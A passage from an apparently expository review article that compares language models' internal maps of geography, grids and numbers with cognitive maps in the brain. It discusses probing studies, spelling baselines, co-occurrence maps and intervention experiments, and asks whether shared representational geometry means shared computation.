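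Their probe is the same kind of regression that researchers use to calculate brain scores, but it predicts latitude and longitude instead of voxel responses. The table gives *R*², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the probe explains for places not used to fit it.

| Places | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
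| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

Larger models scored higher, and within each model the scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe did little better than a linear one, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. This differs from a grid code, which a linear probe can miss almost entirely.

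The scores barely changed when Gurnee and Tegmark put a question about the place's coordinates before its name, which suggests that the model retrieves the location even without being prompted for it. But adding ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

### What the spelling of a name gives away

A place called Saint-something-sur-something is probably in France, and a probe could learn this from the letters alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well spelling alone predicts location by training predictors on how often each name contains each sequence of two to four characters. The predictors reached an *R*² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York City. For the world and the United States, these scores are about half to two-thirds of what the probes achieved.

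Garg treats the spelling score as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

(*R*² − floor) / (1 − floor).

For the largest model and world places, this is (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.77. Across the world and US datasets, the probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the variance that spelling left unexplained. These figures are approximate. An *R*² of 1 may be impossible for any probe, in which case the true shares are higher. A better predictor based on spelling would raise the baseline and lower the shares.

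Part of the floor probably comes from how Gurnee and Tegmark prepared the names. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province attached, and they moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The first word of that name is enough to place the county roughly.

For New York, neither model scores clearly higher than spelling alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spelling score runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below that range, and the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.36 is within it. Names of places in the city often contain a borough or a number, which could account for the whole score. Gurnee and Tegmark took the largest model's improvement as a hint that still larger models might form detailed maps of cities. Later models may do so, but these scores are not evidence for it.

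### Coordinates or country labels

A model could beat the spelling baseline without having a map. Suppose its hidden states record only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could still predict the place's approximate latitude by giving each country label a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre. Those latitudes would come from the probe's training data rather than from the model's hidden states.

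A probe that predicts only the centre of each place's country can score very well. Suppose two countries have equally many places, one country is centred at 50 degrees north and the other at 10, and latitudes within each have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The variance between the countries is 20² = 400 and the variance within them is 5² = 25. The probe's *R*² is then 400/425, or 0.94, which is higher than any linear score in the table.

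Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by leaving whole countries, states or boroughs out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This share is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for guessing. For the largest model, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out countries, from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433 for New York boroughs.

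The 0.164 result is good evidence that the hidden states contain something about how countries are arranged, because the probe could not have placed an unseen country at all if they held only unrelated country labels. However, the probe got the unseen countries' relative positions roughly right but their absolute positions wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, because the model might have labels at several levels. A label for Scandinavia would let the probe put Norway near Sweden without any coordinates for either. They guess that the model describes each place relative to reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods.

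The map seems to represent different kinds of place in the same format. Leaving one kind, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training and then testing the probe on that kind raised the share only from 0.113 to 0.147.

### Switching off space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some whose activity varies with a place's location, for both cities and landmarks. Since these neurons were not trained on coordinates, this suggests that the map is in the model and is not a product of the probe's training.

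The researchers tested what the neurons do by setting one at a time to zero in the smallest Llama-2 model and finding the Wikipedia passages where its predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most of these passages described climates. For another, many were sentences about the tallest or oldest thing in Europe, where the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe". The neurons therefore contribute to some predictions about places. But a neuron that tracks climate will also track latitude, and a list of the ten worst-affected passages does not show how much the neuron matters in other passages.

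A more informative test would change the model's internal representation of a location and check whether its answers change to match. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test for time. When they fixed the activity of one "time neuron" at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. In their location experiments, they only switched neurons off.

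### Cities that newspapers mention together

Web pages give the coordinates of many places, so a language model could have memorised some of them. But much simpler methods can recover a rough map from text without any coordinates. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that writers mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph of three American newspapers, using a sample of three to five million words from each newspaper. They used latent semantic analysis, a standard technique, to reduce these counts to 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar paragraphs had similar numbers even if they never appeared together. They then placed 50 large US cities on a plane so that the distances between them matched their dissimilarities in the text as closely as possible.

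The resulting maps resembled the real one, with correlations of 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Counting direct co-occurrences in a trillion words from the web gave 0.32. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet. Their average marks correlated at 0.81 with true longitude and 0.83 with true latitude, while the newspaper maps correlated at between 0.29 and 0.61. *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014) later showed that better ways of counting co-occurrences improve the estimates.

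These maps depend partly on what people choose to write about. Cities that the newspapers mentioned often were generally easier to place than rarely mentioned ones. The *Los Angeles Times* gave larger errors for western cities than the two New York papers did, but smaller errors for midwestern ones. A local newspaper has many reasons to mention a nearby city besides its location, which may make the map less accurate near the newspaper's home city.

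Gurnee and Tegmark cite a similar study by Louwerse and Nick Benesh that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so the geography it found must have come from J. R. R. Tolkien. This is the clearest example of the copying problem, in which an accurate map recovered from text may be evidence only that the writer had a map.

Distances alone cannot determine which way is north, because turning a map upside down or reflecting it leaves them unchanged. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the true map from one with north and south reversed. According to *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022), a geographic map does not strictly require any spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. The success of these simple methods supports that claim for maps in general but does not show that people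 form their maps this way.

### How distance turns into waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why a linear probe can read such maps. They study word-vector models, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Their main assumption is that the distance between two places alone determines how much more often than chance their names appear together.

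Suppose four towns are evenly spaced around a lake, at its east, north, west and south ends. The table gives a co-occurrence score for each pair, which is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information.

| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| North | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| West | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

A word-vector model finds the *eigenvectors* of this table. Each eigenvector is a list of four numbers, one for each town, and multiplying it by the table only scales it by some factor. One example is the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which is high in the east and low in the west. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8. The second row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the third gives −0.8 and the fourth gives 0. The result is the original list multiplied by 0.8. The table has four such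 patterns.

| Pattern | East | North | West | South | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| East–west wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| North–south wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

These are the waves that fit around a ring of four places. Any other scores that depend only on distance would give the same waves, since the scores affect only the factors.

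To get the word vectors, one scales each pattern to length 1 and multiplies it by the square root of its factor. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for every town, the vectors are:

- East: (0.63, 0, 0.32)
- North: (0, 0.63, −0.32)
- West: (−0.63, 0, 0.32)
- South: (0, −0.63, −0.32)

If each town is 10 kilometres from the centre of the lake, multiplying the first number by 15.8 gives its distance east of the centre, and multiplying the second by 15.8 gives its distance north. A linear probe does these multiplications. The model has learned only how often the names occur together, and the probe supplies the kilometres and the compass directions.

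Some coordinates need more than one wave. If the towns on a shore road are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first two waves explain 80 per cent of the variance in the numbers and the alternating wave explains the rest. On larger maps, slow waves usually have the largest factors, so they dominate the vectors, and a probe adds faster waves for finer detail. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a two-dimensional map, the bound on the probe's squared error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of components, so halving the bound takes about four times as many components.

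Their exact result for maps assumes evenly spaced places on a surface without edges. For the 48 contiguous US states, they instead calculated the patterns numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The slowest patterns looked much like those in word vectors, text-embedding models and a language model. The match is encouraging, but it was judged by eye, and neighbouring states also share labels such as "the South" or "New England", which would produce similar slow patterns.

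The map also does not depend on two names appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia counts, and the vectors for the months still formed a ring in the right order. Words such as "ski" appear more often with winter months than with summer ones, and many such words together are enough to determine the order. Karkada and colleagues argue that the same holds for geography. But *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional word-statistics models need the city names to co-occur, although a model that stores individual instances does not. The two findings may be compatible, because indirect evidence works only if the text contains enough other words whose use varies with location.

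This account explains why language models, which train on similar text, should converge with one another on geography. It gives much less reason to expect convergence with rats, which don't learn from text. The proofs also cover only word-vector models. A language model can learn that one town is north of another from a sentence saying so, but a table of symmetric co-occurrences omits that information.

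### The same waves in theories of grid cells

In Dordek and colleagues' model of grid cells, the overlap between two place cells' firing fields depends only on the distance between the fields. The best connection patterns are therefore made of waves, for the same reason as in the lake example. Comparing the two derivations suggests that periodic patterns could appear in both a brain and a word-vector model simply because similarity depends on distance in both, even though they share no task.

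Karkada and colleagues also remark that a grid cell's firing pattern can be interpreted as the sum of a few waves. But word vectors contain waves of many frequencies, with the lowest frequencies strongest, whereas the cells of a grid module share a single spacing. Finding waves in a language model's map of the world would therefore be weak evidence that the model has anything like grid cells.

### Reno and San Diego

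People's maps are also less accurate than an atlas, and their errors are systematic. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the northeast, but Reno is to the northwest. Nevada is mostly east of California, and people seem to infer from this that Reno is east of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe proposed that memory is hierarchical. In their model, people store the relation between two places only if both are in the same larger unit, and otherwise infer it from the relation between the units.

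Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put the same question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 ten times each. GPT-3.5 answered correctly eight times, GPT-4 twice and Llama-2 never. In seven of the test's 14 questions, the position of a state, country or continent could be misleading. GPT-4 answered 33 per cent of these correctly, compared with 86 per cent of the others. None of the three models ever said that Toronto is southeast of Portland, Oregon. People make this mistake too, presumably because Canada is north of the United States.

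The resemblance to human errors is suggestive, but the test is small. Each model tended to repeat its answer to a question, so the 70 attempts at misleading questions amount to little more than seven observations. The misleading pairs are also harder for anyone, because they lie an average of 12 degrees from a due north–south or east–west line, compared with 19 for the others. On the three transatlantic questions, the models correctly answered that New York is northwest of Lisbon, but usually also wrongly put Chicago northwest of Monaco and Philadelphia northwest of Rome. These results are ambiguous, because always answering "northwest" for the direction from Europe to America would explain all three.

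Fulman and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up people's mistakes, or simplified descriptions, from text. Word statistics could also produce the error, because Reno appears in many of the same contexts as other places in Nevada. A hierarchical memory like the one Stevens and Coupe proposed is therefore only one possible cause.

These models are now old, so the results do not show whether current ones make the same mistakes.

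### Having coordinates and using them

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) found in *GPSBench* that adding coordinates to the questions in other geographic benchmarks can substantially improve language models' answers, even though a probe can already read coordinates from a model's hidden states. The added coordinates may help partly because the model's internal map is too coarse. If the longitudes of US places have a standard deviation of 13 degrees, an *R*² of 0.864 leaves a typical error of 13 × √(1 − 0.864), or about 4.8 degrees, and Reno is only 2.7 degrees west of San Diego. Imprecision cannot be the whole explanation, because Fulman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could print the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong.

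Truong and colleagues' main results also distinguish knowing where places are from calculating with coordinates. They tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, without tools or instructions to reason step by step. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent at calculating distances from coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming the city at given coordinates, but it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time. Models usually got the country right. On average, they named the correct city 14.7 per cent of the time in North America and 2.6 per cent in South Asia. One would expect this regional gap if a model's map is more accurate for places covered more in its training data.

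In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use spatial information. They gave abstract problems to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each problem, an object starts at the origin and follows a series of commands, such as moves and rotations. Probes could partly read the object's position from the middle layers, with an *R*² of about 0.4. When they replaced activity in these layers with activity for a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position, so the model used the information, at least in this task.

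They describe the representations as transient and weakly integrated into the final answer, partly because the probes' scores fall sharply in the last layers. The fall alone does not show this, because the position is no longer needed in the last layers once earlier layers have used it to work out an answer. Stronger evidence is that different spatial tasks relied on largely different features, with an overlap of only 12 to 18 per cent, whereas an animal's map is supposed to support many inferences at once.

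The failure was clearer for heading, the direction someone faces after several turns. In problems that required tracking it, probes could not recover it and the models did little better than guessing. An and colleagues also report that removing the most important "spatial" features lowered accuracy on these problems by 29 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because accuracy was already close to chance.

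A model can also make correct inferences without a map. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short descriptions of family trees, age orderings and other relations. For example, a prompt might say that Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol. The researchers then replaced the hidden states for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so they had represented the family's structure separately from the names.

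However, Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored the relations as separate links and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everyone in one coordinate system. This is closer to Stevens and Coupe's account of human memory than to a map. The finding concerns relations that the models had just read, so it does not contradict the geographic probes, which test knowledge from training. But it means that a correct answer about who is older, or perhaps which town is farther north, is not evidence that the model used a map.

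### Comparison with the brain's map

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) offers a closer parallel with place cells. Llama-3 models had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, choosing one move at a time. When the prompt gave explicit coordinates, the largest model succeeded in 98 per cent of trials. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the activity of some units correlated with the agent being in a particular square. But the prompt stated the agent's current position at every step, so the model did not have to update it from its own moves. Linear readouts trained on one way of describing the grid also mostly failed on others, whereas a place cell keeps firing at the same location when landmarks disappear or the lighting changes.

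The table compares the two maps on six properties.

| Property | Hippocampus and entorhinal cortex | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One animal's movements and senses | Text by many people, some of whom had seen maps |
| Coordinate frame | Mostly local. Many place cells change between rooms, and grid patterns can shift during a journey. | Probes find one frame for the whole world, but the probe supplies the axes and units. |
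| Single-unit code | Place cells fire at one or a few spots, and grid cells fire on a triangular lattice. | Some neurons follow the location of named places. Some units in Martorell's task correlate with particular cells. |
| Updating by movement | Grid activity tracks movement even in darkness. | Reading a place name requires no updating. In An and colleagues' tasks, probes could partly read position but not heading. |
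| Use in planning | The direction that a mouse's grid cells encode drifts, and the drift predicts which way it heads home. | Changing activity in middle layers shifts answers about movement in abstract tasks. Gurnee and Tegmark only switched space neurons off. |
| Distortions | Firing fields shift only partly when walls move, and maps of large spaces break into fragments. People's judgements lean towards the positions of states and countries. | Older models made some of the same errors about direction. Newer ones were less accurate for South Asia than for North America. |

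The maps differ most in their source and in how they change with movement. But the recordings in the first column come mostly from rodents in small enclosures, while the errors about Reno come from people answering questions about a continent. Few of those people can have learned where Reno is by tracking their own movement from San Diego. As Louwerse and Zwaan point out, people learn the geography of large areas partly from maps, pictures and language. A language model's map of the world may therefore resemble what a person remembers from atlases and conversation more than it resembles neural recordings from rats.

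## Tests of whether shared geometry means shared computation

Even if a language model's map of the world closely matched the one in a person's memory, the model might use it differently. Inferring shared reasoning from a shared map assumes that systems with the same representational geometry also compute alike. Researchers can test this assumption on artificial networks, because they can record every unit and change its activity. The assumption fails often enough that a similarity score alone is weak evidence about how a system works.

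### A computation that barely shows

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question is whether one particular entry is a 1. The hard question is whether four other entries contain an odd number of 1s. The trained networks answer both correctly, even for new lists. In the last hidden layer, one weighted sum gives the easy answer and another gives the hard answer, so the two have the same role. Yet the easy answer explains more than 50 per cent of the variance in that layer's activity, while the hard answer explains only about 5 per cent.

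This imbalance can make a similarity score misleading. Suppose the hidden layer has only two units. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy answer, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard answer. The sign of each unit gives one answer, so the network has both. Its four activity patterns are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In representational similarity analysis, the distances among these patterns correlate at 0.998 with those in a network that has only the first unit, and at −0.44 with those in a network that has only the second. By this measure, the network seems to compute only the easy feature.

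The trained networks gave the same misleading result. Networks that answered both questions looked very similar to those trained only on the easy question and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not even look much like one another.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. A network usually learns simple features first, and these dominate the network's activity. When researchers trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed.

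Two networks can give the same outputs but have different geometries, because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. Suppose a network must detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. It could have one unit for "only the first is on" and another for "only the second is on", and output yes if either is active. Both-off and both-on then produce the same activity. Another network could have one unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and output yes if only the "at least one" unit is active. Both-off and both-on are then far apart, while the two cases with a single switch on produce the same activity.

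Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks, but leave open whether brains have them. If brains do, the biases would affect noise ceilings that researchers estimate from how well one person's recordings predict another's. If two people represent a hard feature in incompatible ways, neither person's recordings will predict that part of the other's activity, and the estimate will count it as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without representing the feature.

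### Calculating with scrambled codes

The same calculation can be done on representations with completely different geometry, as in *homomorphic encryption*, a way of calculating with data that remain encrypted throughout. A toy version encodes each number *n* as the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 101. The codes for 3, 4 and 7 are 8, 16 and 27. Multiplying 8 by 16 gives 128, which leaves a remainder of 27, so someone who sees only the codes can add 3 and 4 without knowing either number. But the codes for 8, 9 and 10 are 54, 7 and 14, so neighbouring numbers need not have neighbouring codes. Real encryption schemes are much harder to break, and some allow any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

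A system that worked this way could carry out the same steps as an ordinary calculator, even though its codes would look nothing like the calculator's. A low similarity score therefore does not prove that two systems compute differently. A high score does not prove that they compute the same thing either, since Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks with the same hidden geometry can compute different functions.

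Lampinen and colleagues present encryption as a conceptual extreme and do not suggest that brains use it. Encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and they suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler codes that resemble each other more. The example shows that geometry can be a poor guide to computation, but it does not show how often this happens in systems that learn.

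### Language models that agree when they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang compared the representations of 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The representations were more alike on problems that few models solved than on problems that most solved, the opposite of what one might expect if models converge because they represent the world correctly. Among the 14 smaller models, the average similarity (CKA) was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they included the two largest models.

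Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models share a way of encoding problems but not a way of reasoning about them.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. CKA scores tend to be inflated when models have many more dimensions than there are items, and each group contained only about 200 problems. The neighbour score showed the same difference (0.645 against 0.584), so the gap is probably not just an artefact of CKA. But the gap varies by subject. CKA was higher on failed problems than on solved ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, almost the same for everyday situations, and lower by 0.122 in mathematics. The average gap across the four subjects is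 only 0.02. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the mathematics result.

It is also unclear how well the study measured failure. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model solved 51 per cent of the problems, while its 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 55 per cent. The scoring may have rejected some correct answers because of their format.

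The models' different vocabularies could explain the drop in similarity after the decision point more simply than different reasoning could, because each model's last layers have to prepare a choice among its own tokens. The paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, and applied it to another model. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers to the five problems all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent in a larger set. Small effects are unsurprising, because the information that predicts whether a model will answer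 correctly may not be the information it uses to answer.

In the paper's simpler and more informative comparison, pairs of models had a CKA of 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Agreement about the answer therefore wasn't what raised CKA in these models.

### Two codes for one grid world

Networks with the same architecture can also develop different codes when they learn about the same kind of world. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with GPT-2's design on text describing walks through a four-by-four grid. Each square had an arbitrary two-letter name, so a walk might begin "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Because the names changed from one walk to the next, a model could not memorise where each one belonged.

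One model learned to predict each step of 120-step random walks. By its eighth layer, a linear probe could recover a square's coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.93, and the directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular. Without further training, the model predicted valid steps on a five-by-five grid 98.3 per cent of the time.

Another model received a walk that visited every square of a grid once, and learned to write the shortest path between two of the squares. It did this perfectly for new walks of the same kind. But it represented squares on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline almost identically, and it found only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the other. It also failed completely when the walk had a different length.

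To test whether the models depended on their maps, the researchers erased the hidden states of all earlier direction words at the input to one layer at a time. They asked the random-walk model to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps by naming the starting square. Accuracy was close to zero when they erased the directions in the early layers, but 100 per cent from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model had transferred the necessary information from the directions into its representations of the squares. The shortest-path model's accuracy rose only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and the model depended on the direction words throughout its 12 layers.

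Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to exploratory versus goal-directed training, but the models also differed in what they had to predict. The random-walk model had to predict every square on its path, which requires keeping track of position, while the shortest-path model was trained only on its final answer. After further training with random walks as input, the shortest-path model handled more kinds of walk but still depended on the direction words. What a model has to predict may therefore matter more than its input, although the further training may just have failed to replace a method that already worked.

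Even the random-walk model did not always use its map. After two or three steps, it was always right and tended to go back the way it had come, which is always a valid move. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent after about 11 steps and recovered to more than 96 per cent beyond 30, as the tendency to reverse faded. For simple back-and-forth loops, the model's answers no longer depended on the earlier direction words by layer 2, long before the coordinates were complete. Finding a map with a probe therefore does not show that the model used it for a particular answer.

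### Names, roles and links

An intervention can distinguish between methods that give the same answers. In the family-tree experiments by Qin and colleagues, Beth was Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. When the name "Eve" was transplanted from another family, the models treated Eve as if she had replaced Beth, and named Alice as her mother. This rules out the possibility that the hidden states for "Eve" contained a label such as "has mother Daisy", because the models should then have named Daisy, Eve's mother in her original family.

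The researchers also found that a name and its role combine roughly by addition. They subtracted the hidden states for a name in one role from those for the same name in another, which cancelled out the name and left only the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to the hidden states for one person in a new family and subtracted it from those for another, the models answered as if the two people had swapped roles. This worked for most of the models and kinds of relation they tested.

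They then asked how the models work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model could give each person a position in a common coordinate system as it reads, much as an animal updates its estimate of where it is after every step, or it could store "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol" separately and combine them only when someone asks.

To find out, the researchers used a second text in which Beth is Alice's *mother* and also has a daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They inserted the hidden states for "has daughter Carol" from this text into the original one. If these states had encoded Carol's position relative to Alice, the models should have called her Alice's sister. Mostly they still called her Alice's granddaughter, which suggests that they combined separate links on demand. Some answers did shift towards those implied by the second text, especially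 in family trees.

The links can contradict each other. After the researchers edited some of the stored information about Alice, the models answered that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy. A single set of coordinates for the family could not produce both answers.

These findings partly fit theories of cognitive maps in people and other animals. Several of these theories propose that the hippocampus and nearby regions represent the structure of a situation separately from the particular things in it, and bind the two together. This would explain how someone who understands one family tree can quickly make sense of another. Qin and colleagues suggest that brains and language models may have converged on this principle. Comparing distances alone could easily miss such a similarity, because it lies in how the parts of a representation work together.

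The models are closer to accounts in which people store separate relations and search through them when they need an answer. They depart from theories in which path integration assigns each item a position as it comes in. But each text contained only two links among three people, so building a coordinate system would have helped little. It might be more useful for a text with dozens of people or places. The models also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and Qin and colleagues note that such steps could change the representation.

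### Adding numbers by rotation

Language models also have an orderly geometry for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers between 0 and 99. They found that a number *a* lies on a *generalised helix*, which combines a straight line with several circles. Its coordinates are *a* itself and the pairs

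cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with *T* = 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 3, 13 and 23 are at the same point. Adding 7 and 8 means adding their angles, 252 and 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with *T* = 100, the angles are 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, which add up to 54 degrees, the position of 15.

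To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with one number changed, then replaced the hidden state for that number with the original number's position on the helix. The helix describes a number with only nine coordinates, but this replacement raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original hidden state. A nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09.

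"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J, which represents numbers as positions on a helix, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about the two numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix position of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that turns two helix positions into a third, so their evidence that the model adds by rotation comes from the inputs and outputs of this step. They accept that models may also use other methods, and they cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm.

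Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix that language models use to represent numbers with decimal digits, which also repeat every 10 and every 100. A person and a model may therefore both treat 3, 13 and 23 as related. But people who learn to add on paper start with the units column and carry to the next, and the model may use different steps. A similarity score would reflect the shared grouping but not the difference in method.

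The rotations resemble the rule that Dorrell and colleagues derived for path integration, in which a step has the same effect wherever the animal starts. Adding 8 turns a given circle by the same angle, whatever the other number is. But the periods are quite unlike those of an efficient grid code. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 distinguish only 10 numbers before they repeat, whereas the corridor's modules of 3, 4 and 5 cells distinguish 60 positions. These periods more likely come from the decimal notation of the training text than from the requirements of addition.

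Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how every system they examined represented numbers, including transformers, older recurrent networks and static word vectors. Even a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text had these periods. The systems still differed in what information a linear probe could recover. From a transformer's number vectors, the probe could usually recover a number's last digit (its remainder when divided by 10). From those of a recurrent network trained on the same text, it did no better than chance, even though that network's period-10 pattern was stronger.

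A representation of numbers can have a pattern with a period of 2 even when no cut-off separates odd from even. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 are at points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 are at points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Odd numbers are one point higher on average, which produces the pattern, but 1 and 2 share a point, as do 3 and 4, so any cut-off misclassifies some numbers. In navigation networks, too, a regular pattern may contribute little to the computation, for example when band cells track position and the grid-like units are by-products.

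### Swapping activity between systems

Similarity scores compare the activity of two systems in response to the same items, so they do not measure what either system would have done if its activity had been different. Researchers can change the activity to test whether a system uses a representation, as with the helix. They can also use such changes to choose between two accounts of how a system works if the accounts predict different answers after the change, such as "sister" and "granddaughter".

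Interventions can also miss parts of a network's computation. Researchers usually choose what to change by looking for features that explain a lot of variance, so they may never test one that explains little, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm another that normally contributes to the same answer, making the first look like the only one.

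*Model stitching* extends interventions to pairs of networks. Researchers convert one network's activity into a form that another can use, then let the second network finish the task. But success doesn't mean that the two work alike. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) reports that researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. The conversion may draw on activity that the first network never uses, and it only has to produce a few states good enough for the second to finish the task.

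Grant proposes a stricter test that works in both directions. For each network, the method finds a rotation that gathers the information relevant to a task into a few coordinates. It then swaps the values of those coordinates between the networks and checks whether each network's behavior changes to match. For example, if a network that has counted five objects receives a count of three from the other, it should produce three responses. Grant found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on whether they have to reproduce a count or use it in another way, such as rounding it.

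A small study of language models shows how a match between representations can fail to carry over to behaviour. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a network to convert hidden states from one model to another. For three pairs of models, the converted state was compared with the second model's states for 20 questions, and it was closest to the correct one 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted converted states as the second model generated text, the output matched the original question in 23 per cent of trials for one pair and in none for the other two. Each pair had only 30 trials, and imperfect conversion could explain the failures, so the models may share more than this experiment detected.

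Nobody can yet exchange activity between a language model and a human hippocampus in this way. Grant has developed a version for when researchers can record one system but not alter it, though so far only with artificial networks. The closest experiments in animals are ones like that of Gil and colleagues, who disrupted grid cells in mice and then tested path integration. Such experiments can show that a brain needs a certain code for a task, but not whether a language model's code could do the same job.

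## What a matching map would say about humanlike reasoning

Suppose neuroscientists record people's brain activity as they find their way around a familiar city, and a language model's hidden states for the same landmarks turn out to have the same geometry. To conclude that the model thinks about the city much as its residents do, as many people would, we would need separate evidence for each of several further claims. The match would also be weak evidence of humanlike reasoning if the model would have developed the same map however it reasoned.

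### From a readable map to humanlike reasoning

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode coordinates | Good estimates for places, and ideally whole countries, that the probe never saw | Strong for the world and the United States, but no better than spelling for New York City |
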